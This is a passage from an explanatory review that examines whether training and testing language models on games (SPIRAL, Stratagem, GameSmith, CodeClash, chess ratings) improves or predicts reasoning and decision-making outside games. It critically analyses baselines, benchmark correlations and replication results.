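where φ runs from 0 for reasoning tied to the game to 1 for general methods such as listing cases, and ψ runs from −1 to +1 depending on whether the reasoning deepens and adapts from turn to turn. If a win has an advantage of 0.7, it counts as 0.9 when the reasoning is general and developing well. If the reasoning is tied to the game and doesn't develop, the win counts for nothing.

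Feng, Yin and colleagues also reran SPIRAL with its published code, so readers can compare the two papers' results for the same starting model, Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Test | Untrained (SPIRAL paper) | Untrained (Stratagem paper) | SPIRAL (its own paper) | SPIRAL (rerun) | Stratagem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.4 | 65.8 | 78.2 | 71.0 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 19.7 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
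| AIME 2025 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 42.4 | 50.0 | 61.6 | 45.0 | 60.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 33.3 | 33.3 | 41.8 | 34.7 | 39.9 |
| Minerva Math | 29.4 | 24.3 | 42.6 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 30.6 | 30.6 | 40.1 | 36.4 | 38.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 47.2 | 58.5 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| Average | 34.0 | 33.1 | 44.5 | 37.5 | 43.3 |

In the rerun, SPIRAL gained 4.4 points on average instead of 10.5, and on AMC 2023, another school competition, the model did worse than before training. This is the closest result to a failed replication, but the rerun may simply have trained for less time. Feng, Yin and colleagues report about 30 processor-hours for a training run, while the original run took about 200 on a faster processor.

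Stratagem did much better than the rerun of SPIRAL but slightly worse than the results in SPIRAL's own paper, so it isn't clear that scoring the reasoning helps. The two papers also report MATH-500 scores for the same untrained model that differ by 7.6 points, which is more than the 4.8 points SPIRAL gained on that test.

The most striking gains rest on very few questions. Stratagem doubled the score on AIME 2024 by answering six of 30 questions correctly instead of three, and quadrupled it on AIME 2025 by answering four instead of one. The researchers also tried five values for the weight of ψ, and the number of correct answers on AIME 2024 ranged from three to seven. They compared these values on the same benchmarks they used for the final comparison, which tends to overstate the performance of the best one.

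Stratagem also beat SPIRAL on all five tests with an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B. The comparison doesn't include the model's scores before game training, so it doesn't show how much either method helped.

### GameSmith: more games and better controls

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, suspected that SPIRAL's three games were too few. They had a language model write new games inside fixed templates, where it could not change the code for rewards and hidden information. A second model from another developer then wrote its own program for each game from the same rules. The researchers replayed both programs from the same random seeds and rejected the game if any result differed. The final set had 26 new games and the three from SPIRAL, in 336 variants.

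Training has two stages. First, Qwen3-32B plays the games against itself, and the smaller model learns to reproduce its reasoning and moves, a process called distillation. The smaller model then improves through self-play.

With hundreds of variants, SPIRAL's running average for each one and each seat rarely has enough games behind it. GameSmith combines the average result of the other plays of the same game in the current batch with a prediction from the game's features, such as its board size:

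baseline = (*K* × batch average + 4 × prediction) / (*K* + 4)

*K* is the number of other plays in the batch. Each game normally gets five plays, so *K* is 4, which weights the batch average and the prediction equally. If they are +0.5 and +0.1, the baseline is +0.3. The method also subtracts an estimate of how good the current position is.

As controls for transfer, Li, Zhang and colleagues trained three other copies of each model on data distilled from the same teacher. One copy trained on SPIRAL's three games, one on reasoning problems that aren't games, and one on the new games with the reasoning removed, leaving only the boxed move. The first two datasets matched the new-game data in amount of text. The table gives the average score on 13 benchmarks.

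| Model | Untrained | Moves only | Non-game problems | SPIRAL's games | New games | New games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 28.8 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 13.3 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 8.4 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 17.7 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Training on games improved Qwen3-4B-Base by 17 points, but training on the non-game control problems improved it by 15.3, so games added 1.7 points. The games' advantage was about three points for Qwen3-8B-Base and GLM, but for Mistral the non-game problems worked better by 5.8 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from learning to reason the way Qwen3-32B does, whatever the subject.

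The speed of the improvement supports the same conclusion. With the new games, Qwen3-4B-Base needed only about 1,000 recorded games to reach 62.3, and training on more recordings brought no further gain. Adding more kinds of games did help, raising the result from 59.1 with four families to 63.5 with 23.

Games had a clearer advantage in mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 45.7 on the mathematics tests after training on the new games and 40.6 after training on the non-game problems, even though 43% of those problems were competition mathematics. Qwen3-8B-Base and GLM showed a similar gap. The new games also led to higher mathematics scores than SPIRAL's games, which Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute to the arithmetic in the scoring of their betting and negotiation games. If that arithmetic also explains the lead over the non-game problems, the benefit comes from practice at calculating rather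 than from strategic play.

Self-play then added between 0.3 and 2.8 points, but this stage had no non-game control. The researchers argue that game results provide a reward that annotated data can't. Mathematics problems with known answers also provide one, so the researchers could have included such a control.

### Could something other than the games explain the gains?

Better answer formatting is an obvious possible explanation for higher mathematics scores after game training. In Stratagem, the prompts for the games and the mathematics tests both ask the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. A base model that has played thousands of games has therefore practised the format the tests require.

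Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that most understated the untrained models' scores. In several cases, the trained model did worse than a properly tested untrained one. A LessWrong post on the same analysis, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM*, lists ways to raise scores without training, such as using the correct prompt format, the recommended sampling temperature and a few worked examples.

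Two results suggest that game training does more than teach models how to format answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues gave their untrained base models worked examples on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and game training still raised Qwen3-4B-Base's scores by 9.5 and 11.3 points. In GameSmith, models trained only to put a move in a box got much worse. But that control taught them to answer without thinking, so it doesn't rule out that game training helps by teaching models to think first and then answer in a box.

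Perhaps almost any reinforcement learning would improve other abilities. *Mirage or Method?*, an ICLR paper, notes claims that one training example can work as well as a whole data set and that rewards needn't be very accurate, but adds that nobody is sure when this holds. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a possible explanation. They gave a model two options that were equally good on average, and GRPO, the method behind much of the chess training described earlier, drifted towards whichever option the model already preferred. If the answer a model prefers is usually right, this drift raises its score even though the reward contains no information. The older method REINFORCE didn't drift, and SPIRAL uses a form of REINFORCE, so this explanation fits SPIRAL less well.

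*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) tested the idea directly, on logic-style reasoning tasks instead of games. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers improved the model's performance on other tests. The same amount of reinforcement learning with rewards unrelated to correctness did not. Training the model to imitate 100,000 correct solutions taught it the task but didn't improve its performance on other tests either. A game study could use this design by training one copy of the model on random game results instead of real ones. SPIRAL's training against a random opponent comes close, but the model's moves still had some effect on the result.

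Small tests also exaggerate the gains. SPIRAL's average weights its eight benchmarks equally, so AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, which have 100 questions in total, make up three eighths of the score. They account for about 43% of the gain for Qwen3-4B-Base. Liu, Yu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each of these questions, which removes most of the random variation in the answers, but not the variation from the choice of questions or from a single training run.

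### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Comparing pass@k, the chance of solving a problem at least once in *k* attempts, for small and large *k* helps distinguish a model that has become more reliable from one that can do something new. If training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 30% to 60%, its pass@1 doubles, but its pass@32 barely changes because it was already close to 100%. For a problem the model could never solve, pass@1 and pass@32 both stay at zero.

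Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, ran this comparison on the Absolute Zero Reasoner, a system in which one model writes programming tasks and then learns by solving them. They tested versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters on programming and AIME questions. Self-play raised scores for small *k*. For large *k*, the original model did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

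They conclude that this kind of self-play makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find, and they argue formally that it can't do more, because training can't reward a solution the model never produces. In principle, though, a language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability, so the limit is practical, and longer or more varied training might get past it. They also studied only one system, and it doesn't involve playing a game.

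Greater reliability is useful because a decision agent usually can't retry, but saying that games make a model more reliable is a smaller claim than saying they teach it to reason. The published averages for SPIRAL, Stratagem and GameSmith all measure single attempts, so they can't show whether training improved reliability or reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues already have 32 answers to every AIME question from before and after training, which is enough to tell for those tests.

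## What a game score says about decisions outside the game

A game score could predict how well a model does other work even if training on games improves little else. Similarly, a doctor can learn something about a patient's health from grip strength, although grip exercises wouldn't cure the patient. To test whether game scores are predictive, researchers score the same models on a game and on another task and compare the rankings.

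### Correlations with other tests

Kolasani and colleagues compared their models' chess ratings with their scores on the programming test LiveCodeBench. The correlation was 0.686, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line. If the two scores were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 9% of the time.

Kolasani and colleagues don't state the number of models, but the 9% fits seven data points. With seven, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.95, which includes both no relationship and a nearly perfect one. The points come from at most four models, two of which played at three levels of reasoning effort, so the correlation may partly reflect that longer reasoning helps at both tasks. The paper doesn't identify any outliers, but one unusual data point among seven could change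 the result a lot.

A correlation near 0.7 between two benchmarks would be ordinary. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared a set of common benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, or 0.68 for pairs from different categories such as mathematics and coding. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so most tests agree to some extent. If chess and programming scores each had a correlation of 0.83 with a model's general ability and had nothing else in common, their correlation with each other would still be 0.83 × 0.83, or 0.69.

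A better study would compare models of similar age, or check whether adding a chess rating to a measure of general ability improves predictions of coding scores. It would also need more models, about 25, to distinguish a true correlation of 0.85 from the usual 0.68.

Video games differ in how closely their rankings of models match rankings on other benchmarks. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) compares the rankings of eight models at several games with their rankings on 20 other benchmarks. Rankings at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, correlated with those in mathematics and coding, while rankings at the courtroom game Ace Attorney correlated with those on language tests. The researchers then predicted each game's ranking from five kinds of benchmark. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.93 for Sokoban, but only 0.30 for Super Mario Bros and 0.25 for the number puzzle 2048.

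The high figure is weak evidence, because a formula with five weights and an offset can fit eight models closely whatever the game. The low figures probably reflect noise, since a score that is mostly luck can predict little. Over three runs of Super Mario Bros, GPT-4.1 averaged 2,126 points with a standard deviation of 1,778, and in 2048 many models scored barely above random play.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* identifies the weighted mix of benchmarks that best accounts for the differences between models. The mix captures about half of the variation. BALROG, a test made up of games, has a weight of 0.27 in it, close to the weights of a graduate-level science test (0.30) and a software-repair test (0.23). Models that score higher on BALROG therefore tend to score higher on the other benchmarks too.

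*A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks*, a LessWrong post, groups 27 benchmarks by which models do well on them. All three of its clustering methods put Epoch AI's Chess Puzzles with tests of software engineering, command-line work and economically useful tasks. The writer suspects that all of these require multi-step reasoning, but warns that for many pairs of benchmarks, only a few models had taken both.

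Anthropic's models are an exception. The newsletter Signal to Noise reported in early 2026 that a Claude Opus model had solved 10% of the chess puzzles and GPT-5.2 had solved 49%, although Anthropic had concentrated on making its models excellent at coding. The newsletter attributes the gap to what each company trains its models on after the initial stage. Token limits in the test may account for some of the gap but are unlikely to explain all 39 points. An audit in October 2026 found that several Claude configurations often used up their token budget without submitting a move, but Epoch AI has since changed the software to ask for an answer in such cases and describes the new scores as broadly similar.

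The exception matters because benchmark scores could move together for two reasons. A single ability may underlie them all, in which case chess measures it about as well as anything else. Or developers may work on many separate skills at once, in which case a poor chess score may only show that a company didn't work on chess. The Claude results favour the second explanation.

Tests that don't involve games can also be poor predictors. In *APTBench* (2025), scores on knowledge, mathematics and short coding tests had weak and mostly negative correlations with scores on agent tasks such as software repair and customer service. Epoch AI found much higher correlations, possibly because it compared a wider range of models. A test that separates a 2023 model from a 2025 one may not separate two models released in the same month.

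### The case for games

In its launch post for Game Arena, Google claims that planning and adapting during play resembles "the thinking needed to solve complex challenges in science and business". Kelly similarly argues that Werewolf tests the communication and negotiation that AI assistants need when they work with people and other agents in a company. These are reasonable guesses about why the skills might overlap, but neither post compares game results with performance on that kind of work.

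Google's other argument, that games get harder as the opponents improve, is stronger. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for that model, gives a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. That test has almost no room left to show that a later model is better, while chess still has plenty.

Models can approach the maximum score on games with fixed levels, but how close they get can depend on the software that connects them to the game. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it must work out the rules and goals by playing. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) explains that the lower score came from the standard software and the higher one from an OpenAI-specific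 adapter for managing the model's context.

Epoch AI makes a more modest claim for its chess puzzles. It concedes that "the broader significance of chess is low" but thinks the puzzles plausibly measure planning and spatial reasoning, and they are easy to produce and to make harder. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists them among the 59 tests behind its general index, alongside BALROG and many tests unrelated to games. This is a sensible use of a game score because no conclusion depends on chess alone. However, a correlation between the index and the puzzles is partly circular, since the index includes the puzzles.

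### Three objections

The most obvious objection is that a language model's skill at chess no longer predicts its skill at harder work. GPT-6 Astra can solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, yet *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* rates no language model above 2243, the level of a strong amateur. If chess measured a general ability to plan, the leading models should be far better at it.

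A chess test would be redundant if it ranked models exactly as mathematics tests do. Chess may reveal a weakness that mathematics doesn't, because a player can't take back a bad move the way someone writing a proof can repair a faulty step. If so, the weakness should also appear in other work where mistakes are hard to undo, but nobody seems to have shown that it does. Until someone does, a low chess rating is poor evidence that a model will make bad decisions elsewhere.

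A high rating is also hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, points out that an Elo rating gives real winning chances but "doesn't translate outside of beating others". A 200-point lead at chess means an expected score of 76%, but it doesn't correspond to any particular amount of improvement in planning a budget.

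The second objection is that games leave out difficulties that other decisions involve. Chess has fixed rules, a clear goal and at most one winner. A hospital manager deciding whether to close a ward has no list of legal moves, and patients, nurses and the finance department want different things. If the ward closes, no one will ever learn what would have happened if it had stayed open.

Test designers have already removed some of these simplifications. Poker hides information, a bargaining game can leave both sides better off, and ARC-AGI-3 hides even the goal. Mathematics and coding tests also need answers that someone can mark, so games are no more artificial than most benchmarks. But none of these games comes much closer to the manager's decision. The hardest part of that decision is choosing what to aim for, and every game's scoring settles this in advance.

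A capable agent with a computer and instructions to win at chess has no good reason to pick the moves itself, because it could win far more often by writing or downloading an engine. A test that forbids engines takes away a tool the agent would have good reason to use, like an accounting exam that bans spreadsheets.

The rule that an agent must choose its moves unaided does have a purpose. An agent can hand a decision to a program only if the program can simulate the consequences, and no program can do that for a hospital ward. Unaided play is a stand-in for such decisions, though an odd one, because chess is very easy to simulate. Choosing unaided and handing decisions to a program are different skills and need separate tests.

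### CodeClash: writing the player

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on writing programs that play games for them. Its six arenas included no-limit Texas Hold'em, tank combat and Core War, in which small programs fight inside a simulated computer.

A tournament between two models lasts 15 rounds. In each round, each model has up to 30 turns to edit its code, and then the two programs compete. Each model receives the logs of the contest but can't see its opponent's code. Only what a model has written into its own files carries over to the next round, and it has to decide for itself whether to keep notes, study the logs or run tests. The researchers ran 10 tournaments for each pair of models in each arena, 1,680 in all.

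The table gives ratings on CodeClash's own scale, where 1200 is the starting point.

| Model | All arenas | Core War | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | 1641 | 1248 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | 1199 | 1599 |
| o3 | 1343 | 1348 | 1277 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 | 1339 | 1233 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1200 | 926 | 1429 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | 1043 | 978 |
| Grok Code Fast | 1004 | 1170 | 886 |
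| Qwen3 Coder | 952 | 929 | 945 |

The poker column suggests that playing a game and programming a player for it are different skills. GPT-5 Mini's programs came second of eight, but when the same model chose its own bets in Game Arena, it lost more chips than any of the other nine models. The opponents differed, but that alone can't easily explain such a large difference.

People still wrote much better programs than the models did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost every round against a program by a human expert. Yang and colleagues also had models climb two ladders of human-written programs, 58 for the arena RobotRumble and 264 for Core War. They describe GPT-5 Mini's results, 57th and 260th, as the best, but these are probably the worst of the four models in the table, because the models' order matches the main ratings only if the strongest program is ranked first. If so, the best results are 43rd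 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in RobotRumble and 201st for GPT-5 in Core War, and even these beat only about the bottom quarter of the human programs.

The models in CodeClash rarely failed because of the interface, unlike in many chess tests. More than 85% of their commands worked, and giving three of the models a richer set of tools moved them by at most two places on the ladders. They had more trouble learning from results. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 to review the models' work and checked a sample of 100 cases against human judgements. Every model except the two Claude Sonnets made edits that nothing in the logs or tests supported in more than 65% of rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 20%.

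Models that worked more carefully didn't always get better results. o3 had the highest share of unsupported edits, almost 80%, and still finished third. In a variant of Core War that let models read the opponent's previous code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read it in 99% of rounds and had a 53% win rate, while GPT-5 read it in 13% of rounds and had a 75% win rate.

Models that lost a round also tended to lose the next one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all its rounds but fewer than a third of those that followed a loss. Yang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to change a failing strategy. Some of the drop would happen anyway, because the winner of a round probably has the better program, and both programs carry over into the next round.

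The models all date from 2025, and newer ones can handle much longer programming tasks, so these results may understate how well an agent could now build its own player. CodeClash also keeps the clear goal and single winner of an ordinary game, so it addresses only the objection about writing an engine.

### What a game score can support

A game score cannot establish that a model makes good decisions in general, but it can support narrower claims if other evidence backs them up.

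Rule-following is the easiest claim to support, because software can check every move. In the tests by Kolasani and colleagues, models sent about 123 unusable commands and 75 illegal moves per 1,000 moves. The unusable commands may be better evidence about other work than the illegal moves, since nearly every agent has to issue commands in a required form. However, a chess program refuses illegal moves, whereas an agent that handles refunds may be able to break company policy without being stopped. A tester who wants to claim that a model follows rules should therefore add tasks in which the rules are written in ordinary language, have exceptions and aren't enforced by software.

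The useful evidence for state tracking comes from comparing the same model with and without the current board. A model that keeps playing legal moves without seeing the board must be tracking the pieces somehow. Tracking its own work may be a different skill. In CodeClash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files per tournament and never used about 18 of them after the round in which it made them. Showing that state tracking in games carries over to other tasks would require a similar test on something like a warehouse inventory or a software project, where the tester changes things along the way and then asks the model what is where.

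Testing whether a model can plan against an opponent requires full games from unfamiliar positions, against engines of increasing strength. Such games can show that a model looks ahead in chess, but not that it improves with practice. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that it had models play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly and, as of July, saw little evidence that they learned from experience. Rivals outside games change their methods and sometimes the rules, so evidence about decisions outside the game should also include results from a second game with different rules and a task such as a negotiation against skilled people.

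Claims about decisions under hidden information need the most care, because luck can make a weak player look competent. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier set of tests, GTBench, in which models failed at games without chance or hidden information but were competitive at games of chance. The models may handle uncertainty well, or chance may have narrowed the gap between them and better players. Testing them against opponents who exploit predictable play, and adjusting the results for luck, would help distinguish these explanations.

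A poker player knows exactly which cards are in the pack, while an investor or a doctor has to judge how far to trust the evidence itself. To support a claim about that kind of decision, a tester could have the models that played the games assign probabilities to real events, then score those forecasts once the outcomes are known.
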